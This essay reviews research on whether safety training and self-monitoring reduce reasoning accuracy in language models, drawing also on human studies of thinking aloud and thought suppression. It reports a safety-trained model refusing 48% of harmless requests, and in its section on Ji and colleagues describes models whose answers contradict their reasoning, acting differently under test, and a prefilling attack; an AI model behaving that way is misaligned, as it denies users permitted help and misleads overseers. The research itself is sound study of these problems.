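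Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found instead that accuracy still falls when models are trained on safety examples they wrote themselves. They trained five models in three ways on requests from the same source. Training on another model's examples lowered average accuracy from 68.3% to 63.8%. Training on self-written examples lowered it to 64.8%, so using them avoided only 1 of the 4.5 points lost.

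In Fu and colleagues' own method, the model writes a fresh answer to each request during training. A frozen copy of the model, given an extra instruction that steers it towards refusing, supplies its own probabilities for each next token in that answer, and training moves the model towards the copy wherever their probabilities differ. On harmful requests, they differ mostly in the first ten tokens, where an answer might open with "Sure" or "Here". Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the model on every token of a fixed example, including the many that have little to do with whether it refuses. The model trained with the new method averaged 67.9% accuracy, 0.4 points below the original model.

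That average loss is small because gains in programming made up for most of a larger loss in maths, where accuracy on MATH500 fell from 87.6% to 84.0%. The smallest model lost 11.6 points on MATH500, while the two largest lost 1.6 or less. Training a model on its own fresh answers doesn't always prevent such losses either. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) reports that this training largely preserved usefulness, but in *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026), models that work with images drifted towards stock refusals and shorter answers.

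### How much of the model the training changes

Lee and colleagues found almost no loss with self-written examples, while Fu and colleagues found 3.5 points with nearly the same recipe. An important difference is that Fu and colleagues let training change all of a model's weights, while Lee and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which restricts the change. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and adds a correction to them:

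new weights = old weights + scale × (tall matrix × wide matrix)

In the most restricted version, called rank 1, the tall matrix is a single column and the wide one is a single row. A 4,000 by 4,000 block has 16 million weights, but a rank-1 correction to it has only 8,000 numbers to learn and can change the block in only one direction.

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) applied such corrections to three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using DirectRefusal, the data set that did the most damage in Huang and colleagues' experiment. The models became about as safe as with ordinary fine-tuning and kept most of their reasoning accuracy, with slight drops on a few tests. In one of the models, ordinary fine-tuning changed most layers in a way equivalent to 40 to 100 independent directions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that refusing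 needs only one or a few directions, and that the rest of the change disturbs weights that reasoning depends on.

This shows that mismatched examples cause a large loss only when the training method lets them change much of the model. However, when Xie and colleagues used a similar method, training s1.1-7B on the original DirectRefusal examples preserved its accuracy but made it no safer. With rewritten examples, the model gave safe answers 98.7% of the time and scored 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above its original 57.8%. In the best cases, then, safety training causes no measurable loss in reasoning, but this may require both suitable data and a restricted change to the weights.

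### Safety training by reward

Fine-tuning on examples isn't the only way to make a model safe, and Huang and colleagues left open whether reinforcement learning would have the same effect. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, apply it to models of up to 671 billion parameters. They define the tax as

safety tax = max(0, reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after it)

so a model whose reasoning improves has a tax of zero.

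After a brief warm-up on 100 examples, the model responds to harmful requests and earns rewards when its reasoning identifies the danger, when neither the reasoning nor the answer contains harmful detail, when the two agree, and when the answer offers something useful. The rule about harmful detail restricts the content of the model's reasoning, so it resembles a self-monitoring constraint, though the model practises it on dangerous requests and not on maths. Sun and colleagues call the rewards verifiable, but a program can check only the maths and programming answers. GPT-4o scores the safety rewards using written guidelines.

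The model also practises ordinary reasoning problems throughout. At each step, Sun and colleagues work out the change to the weights that would most improve safety, s, and the change that would most improve reasoning, r. If the two conflict, meaning that their product s·r is negative, they correct the safety change:

corrected s = s − (s·r / r·r) × r

Suppose a model had only two weights, with s = (3, −1) and r = (0, 2). Then s·r is −2 and r·r is 4, so the corrected change is (3, −1) + (0, 1) = (3, 0). The correction keeps the change to the first weight, which doesn't affect reasoning, and removes the change to the second, which would have made reasoning worse. The correction is exact only for very small steps, and it protects reasoning only as far as the practice problems represent it.

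| Model | Reasoning accuracy before → after (%) | Safe reasoning on harmful requests before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.9 → 47.4 | 11.0 → 30.6 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 → 64.8 | 24.6 → 77.9 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 → 73.8 | 38.4 → 76.3 |

Only the 7-billion-parameter model showed a tax by Sun and colleagues' definition, and it was 0.7 points. They report just one general test for the largest model, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and its score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. These models learned to reason about danger far more reliably with little effect on their average accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety reasoning inherently harms performance.

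Some individual results were worse than the averages. The 7-billion-parameter model solved ten fewer of 166 programming problems after the training. A version with the same safety scores refused 48% of harmless requests from tests designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, up from 5% before training. Extra training on harmless requests reduced this to 22%.

The definition can also hide a loss, because the models practised reasoning while they learned safety. Suppose practice alone would have raised a model's accuracy from 73% to 76%, and safety training took away 2 points. The model would score 74% and have a tax of zero, even though it would have scored higher without the safety training. When Sun and colleagues removed the correction for conflicts, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 93.1% to 90.6%, so safety and reasoning still conflicted to some extent. Comparison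 with a model trained for equally long on the reasoning problems alone would show how much they conflicted.

### Lasting and momentary costs

A change to the weights affects everything a model does afterwards, whereas a cost of monitoring should disappear when the monitoring stops. If training and monitoring both reduce accuracy, the total loss has two parts:

lasting cost = accuracy of the original model − accuracy of the trained model when it isn't monitoring

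momentary cost = accuracy of the trained model when it isn't monitoring − its accuracy when it is

For example, a model might solve 88% of maths problems before safety training, 84% afterwards and 81% when it also has to check its reasoning. The training would then cause a lasting loss of 4 points, and the checking a momentary loss of 3. Developers could reduce the lasting loss with better training, but the momentary loss would recur each time the model had to check its reasoning.

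The safety tax experiments come closest to measuring the lasting loss in performance. They don't isolate it, because a model may keep checking harmless problems out of habit even when no rule requires it. Counting the remarks about safety in the model's maths solutions would show how often this happens, but none of these studies reports that count. Nor does any of them train a model to flag faults in its own reasoning on ordinary problems, which would be self-monitoring in the strict sense.

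Sun and colleagues compared their trained model's word-by-word predictions with the original's. The predictions differed throughout the responses to safety prompts but hardly at all on general tasks. This suggests that the model reasons about safety when a request calls for it and otherwise works much as before. Any momentary loss in performance would then fall mainly on requests that look dangerous. The maths and programming tests contain almost no such requests, so they would not measure it.

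The performance loss need not be permanent with LoRA, because it keeps its correction separate from the original weights and a developer can remove it. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) proposes using such corrections as removable safety patches, although it studied ordinary chat models, not reasoning models.

The loss that arises during reasoning is easiest to see when the model's weights are left unchanged. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) describes a method that steers a model towards safety in the first few steps of its reasoning. The steered model was as accurate as the unprotected one on maths problems with pictures, and its responses took little extra time. Steering a few early steps demands much less of a model than a rule it has to follow throughout its reasoning.

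Qi and colleagues' experiment with self-evident constraints is harder for the training view to explain. Each model had the same weights with and without the constraints, so safety training can't have caused the loss. A supporter could reply that a maths problem with five odd requirements attached is unlike anything in the model's training data, so the mismatch now comes from the prompt. If so, practice on such prompts should remove the loss without added capacity or more separate representations.

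## The view that self-monitoring is nearly free or helps

People who report on their own thinking often do as well as people who work in silence, and sometimes better. Self-monitoring itself might therefore do little harm to performance, and the losses might come only from particular kinds of it. This evidence bears directly on self-monitoring because participants had to attend to their own thoughts rather than to dots or tones.

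In *Verbal Reports as Data*, the psychologists Ericsson and Simon argue that putting thoughts into words changes them only if the instructions demand information that the person wouldn't otherwise have attended to. Someone working on the puzzle about the five neighbours may already be thinking "the green house is on the left", and saying so aloud requires no new information. But if they are asked why they started with the green house, they may have to find a reason they didn't have in mind. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) makes the same distinction between thinking aloud and describing or explaining one's thinking.

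Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) conducted a meta-analysis of 94 studies that compared people who reported their thoughts with people who worked silently. Double and Birney (2019) recount in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* that thinking aloud alone had no reliable effect on performance, while having to give explanations improved it. Both tended to slow people down, so part of the gain from explaining may come from spending longer on the task.

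Thinking aloud is the least demanding kind of self-monitoring, since the person doesn't have to judge their thoughts or watch for particular ones. A safety rule that requires a verdict on every step is closer to explaining, because the solver wouldn't otherwise have produced the verdict. But the rule may not bring the same benefit, because explaining why a deduction has nothing to do with food, for example, can't expose a mistake in it the way explaining why it holds can.

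### Problems that talking makes harder

The best-known challenge to Ericsson and Simon comes from riddles. In one, a man dies in a car crash and his injured son is rushed to hospital, where the doctor says, "This child is my son!" The doctor is the boy's mother. People tend to get stuck on riddles like this and then see the answer all at once, which is why psychologists call them insight problems. In *Thoughts Beyond Words*, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) suggest that the answer comes from a search of memory that people can't observe or report. Talking keeps their attention on the thoughts they can put into words, which are the ones that got them stuck.

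In their first experiment, students had six minutes for each of six insight problems, with a break two minutes into each. Those who spent the break writing down how they had been tackling the problem solved 35.6% of the problems, and those who did a crossword solved 45.8%. The writers did worse even though they had an extra minute and a half to think about the problem. A second experiment included students who had no break. They solved 51.2%, compared with 47.5% after a crossword and 37.3% after writing, so the crossword hadn't helped.

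In the first experiment, the writers were already behind before the break. They solved 15.3% of the problems in the first two minutes, while the others solved 21.7%. That difference could be chance, but the students knew in advance what they would do during the break, and Schooler and colleagues suggest that expecting to report their strategies may have changed how the writers worked.

Two further experiments used ordinary thinking aloud, the procedure that Ericsson and Simon consider harmless. The students said whatever crossed their minds, and the experimenter prompted them if they were silent for more than 15 seconds. Talking again reduced success on insight problems, by 35 percentage points in the last experiment, but changed it by less than 2 points on problems that people can solve step by step. The step-by-step problems were at least as hard as the others when students worked silently.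 Schooler and colleagues argue that if talking used up a limited capacity, it should have hurt performance on both kinds of problem.

The 35 points probably overstate the usual effect, because Schooler and colleagues chose the three insight problems that talking had harmed most in the earlier experiments. Talking also lowered success on the step-by-step problems, by 29 points, when they told students that some problems need a fresh perspective. The researchers think these students had started searching their memories for something they had missed, even when the obvious approach would have worked.

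Attempts to repeat the finding have had conflicting results, which Macchi, Poli and Caravona (2025) review in *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems*. In 2013 Fleck and Weisberg found no harm from thinking aloud on any of their insight problems. Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty, in *Verbalization and problem solving*, compared 40 people who worked silently with 40 who thought aloud, and found that talking did more harm on spatial problems than on verbal ones, which suggests that part of the difficulty is translating pictures into words. Other experiments did find harm on insight problems. Kiyokawa and Dienes (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Verbal Overshadowing Effect on Insight Problem Solving*, reanalysed earlier data using Bayes factors, which compare how well the results fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. They concluded that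 some studies had wrongly reported no effect.

Macchi and colleagues then ran their own test with 120 students. Half got an insight problem, in which they had to move one line of a stick-figure deer so that it looked the other way. The rest had to replace the letters in a sum with numbers that made it correct.

| Problem | Solved silently | Solved while talking |
|---|---|---|
| Deer (insight) | 57% | 13% |
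| Letter sum (step by step) | 30% | 80% |

These are very large effects, but each comes from one problem and 30 students per group. The talkers also had to explain the procedure they were using, which Ericsson and Simon wouldn't count as simply thinking aloud. The gain on the letter sum therefore fits the meta-analysis, in which explaining helped. The loss on the deer problem suggests that explaining can also hurt when solving the problem requires abandoning the approach being explained.

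Macchi and colleagues disagree with Schooler and colleagues about the cause. They return to the capacity view because they think the hidden work on an insight problem is itself demanding and constant talking takes resources away from it. They cite a 2015 study by Ball, Marsh and colleagues in which people solved more insight problems while repeating a fixed sequence of numbers aloud. Macchi and colleagues say this doesn't contradict them because repeating numbers takes little effort. Still, it is hard to explain by capacity alone why an added task improved performance. Ball and colleagues think the repetition helped by disrupting unhelpful inner speech.

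Most of the maths and programming problems in the model experiments are solved step by step, and reporting did little harm to people's performance on problems of that kind. A reasoning model already works in text, so it doesn't have to turn a picture into words to write a report.

### Who gains from judging their own performance

Rating one's own performance involves more self-monitoring than thinking aloud, because the person has to judge their thinking. Double and Birney review experiments on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which people choose the missing piece of an abstract pattern. Students who rated their confidence after each item scored higher than students who didn't, and took no longer.

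When Double and Birney repeated the experiment with older adults, the ratings helped people who were confident of their reasoning and hurt people who weren't, even after allowing for differences in ability. The two effects cancelled out, so the group's average hardly changed and hid both of them.

The wording of the confidence question, rather than monitoring, may have caused this effect. In a later experiment, people rated how confident they were that two squares were the same colour, a judgement unrelated to the reasoning test. These ratings also helped confident people and hurt unconfident ones, but only when the question included the word "confident". Double and Birney suggest that the word directs people's attention to their beliefs about their own ability. So the wording of a self-monitoring constraint can affect performance separately from the monitoring it calls for, and an experimenter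 would need to test several wordings of a safety rule before concluding that the check itself lowers performance.

Some of the gains came with losses elsewhere. On a timed test, people who gave ratings answered a higher proportion of the items they attempted correctly, but their total scores were no better. In another experiment, people who gave ratings did better on a reasoning test but worse on a surprise test of the rules they had used. Among industry managers, giving ratings seemed to improve scores on easy items and lower them on hard ones, but that comparison was across two separate studies.

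Researchers have collected far more data on judgements of learning, in which people studying a list predict how likely they are to remember each item. *Do Immediate Judgments of Learning Alter Memory Performance?* (Ingendahl, Halamish and Undorf, 2025) pooled 175 experiments on a total of 15,079 adults. Making the judgements improved memory by 0.22 standard deviations overall, enough to put the average person who made them ahead of about 59% of those who didn't. The gain was 0.44 for pairs of related words, but there was a small loss of 0.09 for unrelated pairs. Ingendahl and colleagues also found signs that journals had favoured positive results, so the true average is probably lower.

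A common explanation is that people judge a pair such as "blunt" and "sharp" by how the words are connected, and noticing the connection helps them remember the pair. Unrelated words have no connection to notice, so judging them takes effort without helping memory. Double and Birney propose more generally that monitoring helps when it directs attention to something the task depends on. They also hypothesise that it does harm when it directs attention to something irrelevant.

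Zhao, Liu and colleagues, in *Individual differences in the reactivity effect of judgments of learning*, studied who benefits from judging their own learning. They had 284 people learn related word pairs and separately tested their working memory and attention. People with more working memory gained more from making the judgements. With working memory and other abilities held constant, people who were better at controlling their attention gained less.

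Zhao and colleagues explain this with two opposite effects. Judging every item stops people's minds from wandering, which helps most if they tend to drift off. But the judgement also uses working memory, and people with little of it have less left for learning. So the capacity view can be right that monitoring takes capacity away from the task, even when monitoring improves performance overall. These were tests of memory, though, and reasoning through a long problem may leave less spare capacity than learning a pair of related words.

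### Training a model to assess its own reasoning

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to build self-monitoring into a language model, in *Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring*. They wanted to reduce deception, which they define as a model reasoning in line with one view and then giving an answer that doesn't match it.

Ji and colleagues first collected chains of thought that a reasoning model had written in response to safety prompts. GPT-4o checked each one against a safety policy and wrote a comment saying whether the reasoning was unsafe and why. They then generated a safer final answer from the request, the reasoning and the comment. Human annotators corrected the comments and labels. Finally, the team fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to produce the reasoning, the assessment and the answer themselves, in that order.

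In one of their examples, a user asks how to make bleach and ammonia at home for cleaning. The model reasons that it shouldn't give instructions and could suggest shop-bought products instead. It assesses this reasoning as "safe" but recommends adding a warning that making the chemicals may be illegal, and the final answer includes that warning. The assessment therefore involves some control as well as monitoring.

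Ji and colleagues wrote 180 scenarios to measure deception. They first asked a model for its view in neutral terms, then put it in a situation that gave it a reason to say something else. GPT-4o judged whether the model's reasoning still agreed with its original view while its answer didn't. The table shows how often GPT-4o found this mismatch.

| Version of the model | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
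| Original, prompted to reason | 37.4% | 27.2% |
| Trained on the reasoning and safe answers only | 24.6% | 26.1% |
| Trained on the assessments as well | 20.6% | 15.6% |

Deception fell by 45% in Llama and 43% in Qwen, an average of 43.8% according to Ji and colleagues. The middle row shows how much of this came from the assessments. Training on the reasoning and safe answers alone produced about three quarters of the fall in Llama, but in Qwen about nine tenths of it came only when the assessments were added. The improvement also looks smaller when compared with versions of the two models that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. Those versions deceived 22.2% and 24.6% of the time without any safety training from Ji and colleagues.

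The assessments helped more clearly against an attack in which someone writes the opening of a harmful answer and has the model continue it. The attack succeeded 82% of the time against the original Llama prompted to reason, 23% after training without the assessments, and 5% after training with them.

Ji and colleagues also used the assessments as a reward in reinforcement learning, with another model, Gemma-3-12B. In simplified form, the training tried to maximise

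score = reward for the answer + λ × reward from the self-assessment

The second reward is zero if the assessment finds no deception and negative otherwise. Suppose a deceptive response gets 0.8 for its answer and −1 for its reasoning, while an honest one gets 0.6 and 0. If λ, the weight on the second reward, is 0.1, the deceptive response scores higher overall, with 0.7 against 0.6, but if λ is 0.5 it scores only 0.3. Training raises λ as long as the assessments keep finding deception, until deceptive responses no longer score higher. A model that grades itself could learn to grade leniently, so Ji and colleagues updated the grader only once every 15 steps. Deceptive reasoning became less common, and the model's behaviour differed less between conversations presented as tests and as real use.

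### Whether the assessments cost any accuracy

The paper's experiments don't establish the abstract's claim that the method preserves "task accuracy". They cover deception, attacks on the model's safeguards, and GPT-4o's preferences between pairs of answers. They include no maths, science or programming problems, so they don't measure monitoring's effect on task accuracy.

When GPT-4o judged which answers were more helpful, it preferred the self-monitoring models to the originals about 65% of the time. But against models trained on the same data without the assessments, the self-monitoring Llama lost 60% of the comparisons, and the self-monitoring Qwen won 51%. So most of the gain in helpfulness seems to come from the rest of the training, and in Llama the assessments may have reduced it. This is weak evidence that self-monitoring harms performance, since GPT-4o's preferences don't measure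 accuracy.

A better reason to expect little loss of performance is that the model finishes its reasoning before it writes the assessment, so it never has to interrupt a deduction to check it. It could still reason differently because an assessment is coming, as Schooler and colleagues suspected of their students. Comparing the two trained versions of each model on ordinary maths problems, with the same token limit, would show whether it does. Even a clear result in favour of Ji and colleagues' method wouldn't show that a rule applying throughout the reasoning is harmless, because such a rule would be more demanding.

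### Reasoning about a written policy

In December 2024 OpenAI described a related method, deliberative alignment, which it had used to train its o1 reasoning models. The model learns to recall the relevant parts of a written safety policy while it reasons and apply them before answering. OpenAI first gave a model the policy along with each request and collected reasoning that cited it, and a second model selected the best examples. OpenAI then fine-tuned the model on these examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so that it had to learn the contents. Finally, it used reinforcement learning in which a judge scored the answers against the policy. OpenAI reported that these models were harder to trick into giving harmful answers and also refused fewer harmless requests.

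This is self-monitoring only in a loose sense, because the model mainly examines the user's request rather than its own thoughts. Most of the policy is irrelevant to a geometry problem, so the model can recognise the request as harmless and solve the problem. The o1 models' large improvement in maths over OpenAI's earlier models doesn't show that reasoning about the policy left performance unharmed, because the o1 models had also learned to write long chains of thought. Measuring any effect on performance would require comparing two copies of the same model, only one of them trained on the policy.

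The reinforcement learning experiments by Sun and colleagues come closer to that comparison. They showed almost no average loss in performance, though the models' training on ordinary problems may have hidden a small one.

### When a check pays for itself

Monitoring can improve accuracy only if it repairs more answers than it spoils:

net gain = wrong answers repaired − right answers spoiled by false alarms − right answers lost to the effort of monitoring

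Suppose a model solves 80 problems out of 100. Checking its working for mistakes lets it correct 5 of the 20 wrong answers, but false alarms lead it to change 2 right answers to wrong ones, and the effort of checking makes it get 1 more wrong. It ends up with 82 right. If it checks for weapons content instead, the effort might still make it get 1 answer wrong, but the check doesn't correct any, so it ends up with 79. The second check could be just as easy as the first and still look more harmful, because no corrections offset the loss.

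Even a check for mistakes helps only if the model can tell its mistakes from its correct steps. The best model Theron tested doubted 8.7% of its first errors and 4.1% of its correct steps. If a model with those rates wrote 100 ten-step solutions and got 80 right, it would doubt about 33 of the 800 steps in the right solutions and fewer than 2 of the 20 first errors in the wrong ones. Acting on those doubts would probably do more harm than good.

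Training can improve a model's self-assessment, though unevenly. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten models to predict whether they would answer multiple-choice questions correctly. The correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73, even on topics left out of the training.

On questions unlike those in the training data, however, the models' confidence tracked how consistently they chose the same option rather than how often they were right. Yax and colleagues score consistency from 0, for a model equally likely to choose any option, to 1, for a model that always chooses the same one. A model that puts 97% of its probability on one wrong option out of four, and 1% on each of the others, has a consistency of 0.88 and an accuracy of 1%. A monitor that relies on consistency would accept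 that wrong answer with high confidence. The training also left the models unable to answer the questions while predicting their accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show how much this kind of monitoring would reduce performance.

Some safety rules may offset more of the performance lost to monitoring than others. Checking for weapons content doesn't help a model solve an algebra problem. But a rule against deceptive reasoning might require the model to notice when it has written "this clearly follows" about a step it hasn't worked out, and in algebra that is often where the mistake is.

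## Whether keeping a thought out costs more than watching for it

Many safety rules forbid certain content, whereas thinking aloud and rating one's confidence don't require keeping any thought out of mind. Keeping a thought out requires noticing it and steering away from it, so it should impair performance at least as much as just watching for it.

The capacity and overlap views differ on how much more keeping a thought out should impair performance than watching for it. On the capacity view, the difference should be noticeable, because steering away from a thought uses capacity that watching doesn't. If watching uses almost no capacity, almost all of the loss should come from the steering. On the overlap view, the two could impair performance about equally, because watching for a thought may keep it active, and an active thought could interfere with reasoning whether or not the person has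 to push it away.

### The white bear and ironic process theory

In 1987 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people to try not to think of a white bear. *Taming the white bear* recounts that people sometimes failed while they were trying, and that thoughts of the bear came back more strongly afterwards. Wegner and colleagues thought the distractions people had used caused this rebound. Someone who looks at a computer to avoid thinking of the bear may come to associate the two, so that the computer later reminds them of the bear.

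Wegner's ironic process theory, published in 1994, offers an explanation for why a thought comes back to people while they are trying to suppress it. Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020) describe the theory's two parts in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*. One is an effortful search for other things to think about, as when a dieter tries to think about holiday plans instead of food. The other is an automatic search for the unwanted thought, which checks whether the suppression is working and takes almost no effort. When people are tired, hurried or busy with another task, the effortful search weakens but the automatic one continues, making them more sensitive to the unwanted thought when they are least able to replace it.

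In Wegner's theory, steering takes a lot of mental effort and monitoring takes little. But his monitor runs without the person's knowledge, whereas someone told to report every thought about food has to watch deliberately. Deliberate watching could take much more effort, so the theory doesn't show that a rule requiring only watching would take almost none.

It is also hard to say what the theory predicts for someone trying not to think about food while solving a difficult puzzle. The puzzle should help by giving them something else to think about, but it also takes up the capacity they need to steer their thoughts away from food, which should make those thoughts more frequent.

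### Effects during suppression and afterwards

Wang and colleagues pooled 31 studies that compared people suppressing a thought with people concentrating on it. They measured the difference between the groups in standard deviations. A positive number means that the thought occurred more often, or came to mind more readily, in the people suppressing it.

| When the thought was measured | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
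|---|---|---|
| During suppression, with no added load | −1.38 | −1.84 to −0.93 |
| During suppression, with an added load | +0.34 | 0.07 to 0.61 |
| After suppression | +0.19 | 0.02 to 0.35 |

Without an added load, suppression clearly worked. A difference of −1.38 means that the average person suppressing the thought had it less often than about 92% of the people concentrating on it did. With a load, such as a string of numbers to remember or a painful sensation to tolerate, people trying to avoid the thought had it more often than people trying to have it.

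That reversal doesn't mean that trying to suppress a thought under load is worse than not trying. Load also makes it harder to concentrate on a thought, so the people in the comparison group may have had the thought less than they intended. Wang and colleagues left out studies that compared suppression with thinking freely. Most of the studies they included also didn't vary the load, so the table compares experiments that had a load with different experiments that didn't. *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing* offers another explanation. According to this critique, a second task forces people to keep switching between tasks, and the switching itself can disrupt suppression.

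The effect after suppression is less certain. It was no longer statistically significant when Wang and colleagues corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, notes that 46% of the results in their analysis showed the opposite, fewer unwanted thoughts after suppression. Purdon (2020), in *Thought Suppression*, also describes the findings as highly inconsistent and heavily influenced by experimental design.

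All of these studies counted unwanted thoughts. They didn't measure how well people did on another task, so even a large effect in the table would not by itself be evidence that monitoring hurts performance.

### When the instructions don't name the thought

Other experiments have people suppress a memory without naming it. In the think/no-think task, which Niczyporuk reviews, people first learn pairs of words. They then see the first word of some pairs and either recall the second or keep it out of mind. In a later test, they remember the suppressed words less well than words from pairs they learned but didn't see in the second step. So suppression can make a thought less accessible rather than more.

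The difference may lie in the instructions. Anderson and Huddleston, as summarised by Niczyporuk, point out that a person told not to think of a white bear has to remember the rule, which itself mentions the bear. A safety rule that lists the subjects a model must avoid has the same problem. Niczyporuk replies that people usually manage to suppress the white bear while they are trying, so naming the thought doesn't make suppression impossible.

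The think/no-think task also provides some of the best evidence that suppression impairs other mental work. People are worse at remembering unrelated material they saw around the time they suppressed a thought, an effect Niczyporuk calls an "amnesic shadow". Brain scans show that activity in the hippocampus, which is involved in retrieving memories, falls below its normal level during suppression, which may explain the effect. If the same thing happens during reasoning, someone who pushes away a thought about food might also forget the deduction they had just made about the green house. A language model wouldn't have this problem with a deduction it had written down.

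Hiding an emotion can also impair memory. In experiments that Richards and Gross published in 2000, people who kept their feelings from showing while they watched a film or a series of slides later remembered fewer details. People who reinterpreted the slides to feel less emotion showed no such loss. This suggests that changing how people approach the material may impair memory less than having them keep correcting their reactions to it. But Richards and Gross studied facial expressions, not thoughts, and their comparison group only watched, so the loss could have come from people monitoring their own faces or from holding them still.

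### Separating the watching from the steering

Critcher and Ferguson (2014), in *The Cost of Keeping It Hidden*, tried to find out which part of self-control impairs later performance. In some of their experiments, people in a mock interview had to conceal their sexual orientation while answering questions about their ideal partner, which meant watching for words such as "he" and "her". They then did worse on a separate test. Other people, who had to add false statements or insert particular words but didn't have to watch for anything, showed no measurable decline.

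According to Medical Xpress (2013), Critcher attributes the difficulty to constantly monitoring one's speech for content to edit out. If so, ironic process theory is wrong about which process takes more effort, and watching for a thought might take almost as much effort as keeping it out. The experiments show that changing one's speech can take little effort when no monitoring is involved. But the people who monitored their speech also had to hold words back, so the experiments don't show that monitoring takes much effort when there is nothing to hold back.

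Another of Critcher and Ferguson's results suggests that holding a thought back harms performance more than watching for it does. As Slepian, Halevy and Galinsky (2019) describe it, some people had to avoid common words such as "don't" or "very" during an interview, while others had to avoid a word that was easy to avoid, such as "breakfast". The people avoiding common words did worse on a Stroop task afterwards. Both groups had to watch for a word, but only the people avoiding common words regularly had to stop themselves from saying one. However, the people avoiding "breakfast" may also have stopped watching for it, since they could reasonably expect it not to come up.

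A simple way to express this is

cost of keeping a thought out = cost of watching + (number of intrusions × cost of steering away from each)

Suppose watching for weapons chemistry lowers a solver's accuracy by 2 percentage points, and steering away from it lowers accuracy by another half point each time the subject comes up. On geometry problems it never comes up, so watching for it and keeping it out both lower accuracy by 2 points. On chemistry problems where it comes up six times, watching still lowers accuracy by 2 points, but keeping it out lowers accuracy by 5. The formula leaves out any continuous effort to think about other things, which people need according to ironic process theory. If that effort is large, keeping weapons chemistry out would lower accuracy more than watching for it, even on geometry problems.

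Critcher and Ferguson measured performance after the interview, not during it, so their results depend on ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it for a while. In an early example reported by Baumeister and colleagues, people who had been suppressing forbidden thoughts gave up sooner on unsolvable anagrams, which isn't clearly worse reasoning. Ego depletion is also in doubt. FORRT's *Ego Depletion*, a summary by a group that promotes reproducible research, cites a replication with more than 2,000 participants and signs that journals favoured positive results. Even if ego depletion doesn't exist, watching or steering thoughts could reduce performance while people are doing it, but these experiments would be poor evidence for that.

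### How likely a forbidden word becomes

A language model has to process the words of a prohibition to obey it, so it might show something like the white bear effect. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Don't Think of the White Bear* on nine models with up to about 20 billion parameters. Each prompt gave a topic, such as animals on a farm, and an instruction such as "Do not mention sheep". Up to 1,024 tokens of other text followed, which was either related to the topic, grammatical but nearly empty of content, or a repetition of the surroundings. The researchers then calculated the probability that the forbidden word would come next.

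The measure compares this probability with its average after the longest stretches of text:

rebound = log₂(probability of the word) − average log₂(probability after the longest texts)

The result is in bits, and each bit represents a doubling of the probability. If "sheep" has a probability of 1 in 64 soon after the instruction and 1 in 1,024 after the longest texts, the base-2 logarithms are −6 and −10. The rebound is the difference, 4 bits, so the word is 16 times as likely soon after the instruction as it is after the longest texts.

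Nearly all of the models showed a rebound, and text related to the topic usually produced the strongest one. Mann and colleagues interpret this as a parallel with human thought suppression. But language models tend to repeat recent words, and the reported results include no prompt that names the word without forbidding it, so the rebound may come only from the word's presence in the prompt. "Sheep are common here" might raise the probability of "sheep" just as much as an instruction to avoid the word.

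The effect of distance also fits the human theory badly. If the added text acts as a load, more of it should make suppression harder. Mann and colleagues write in their abstract that longer distractors intensify the rebound, but in eight of the nine models the rebound had fallen to half its peak within the first quarter of the range of lengths. The rebound also has to average zero after the longest texts, because those texts are the baseline. The simplest explanation is that the word's influence fades with distance.

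A large rebound doesn't necessarily change what a model writes. A ten-bit rebound could raise a word's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, and the model would still almost never use it. Several of the models, such as GPT-2 Small, also had no training in following instructions, so for them "Do not mention sheep" was just more text to continue.

Mann and colleagues also switched off the attention heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time, which gives some idea of the mechanism. Some heads made the forbidden word less likely and others made it more likely, and 15 to 20 heads accounted for most of the rebound. So the model seems to have opposing processes, as Wegner thought people do, but heads that only copy recent words could produce the same pattern without any monitoring.

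### Whether a forbidden concept stays active inside a model

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked at models' internal activity instead of their predictions. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a task, such as describing an arctic environment, and either said nothing about white bears, asked it to include one, or told it not to mention one. They repeated this with 17 concepts, including weapons, fraud and self-harm.

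Their measure was a linear probe, a small classifier they trained on sentences with and without a concept to recognise that concept from the model's activity. The probe multiplies each unit's activity by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. These are its average scores at three of the model's layers, using activity at the words most closely associated with the concept.

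| Layer | Concept absent | Concept forbidden | Concept requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 12 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 32 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Forbidding a concept made it far easier to detect than not mentioning it, though usually a little harder than requesting it. The full white bear effect would require the forbidden concept to score higher than the requested one. That happened in a few early layers, but Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that their results don't consistently support the full effect.

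In one early layer, the forbidden concept scored 0.67 and the requested one 0.37 when only the last token of the text was used. The wording of the prompts probably explains this, since the example that forbids the bear ends with "white bear", while the one that requests it ends with "in the description".

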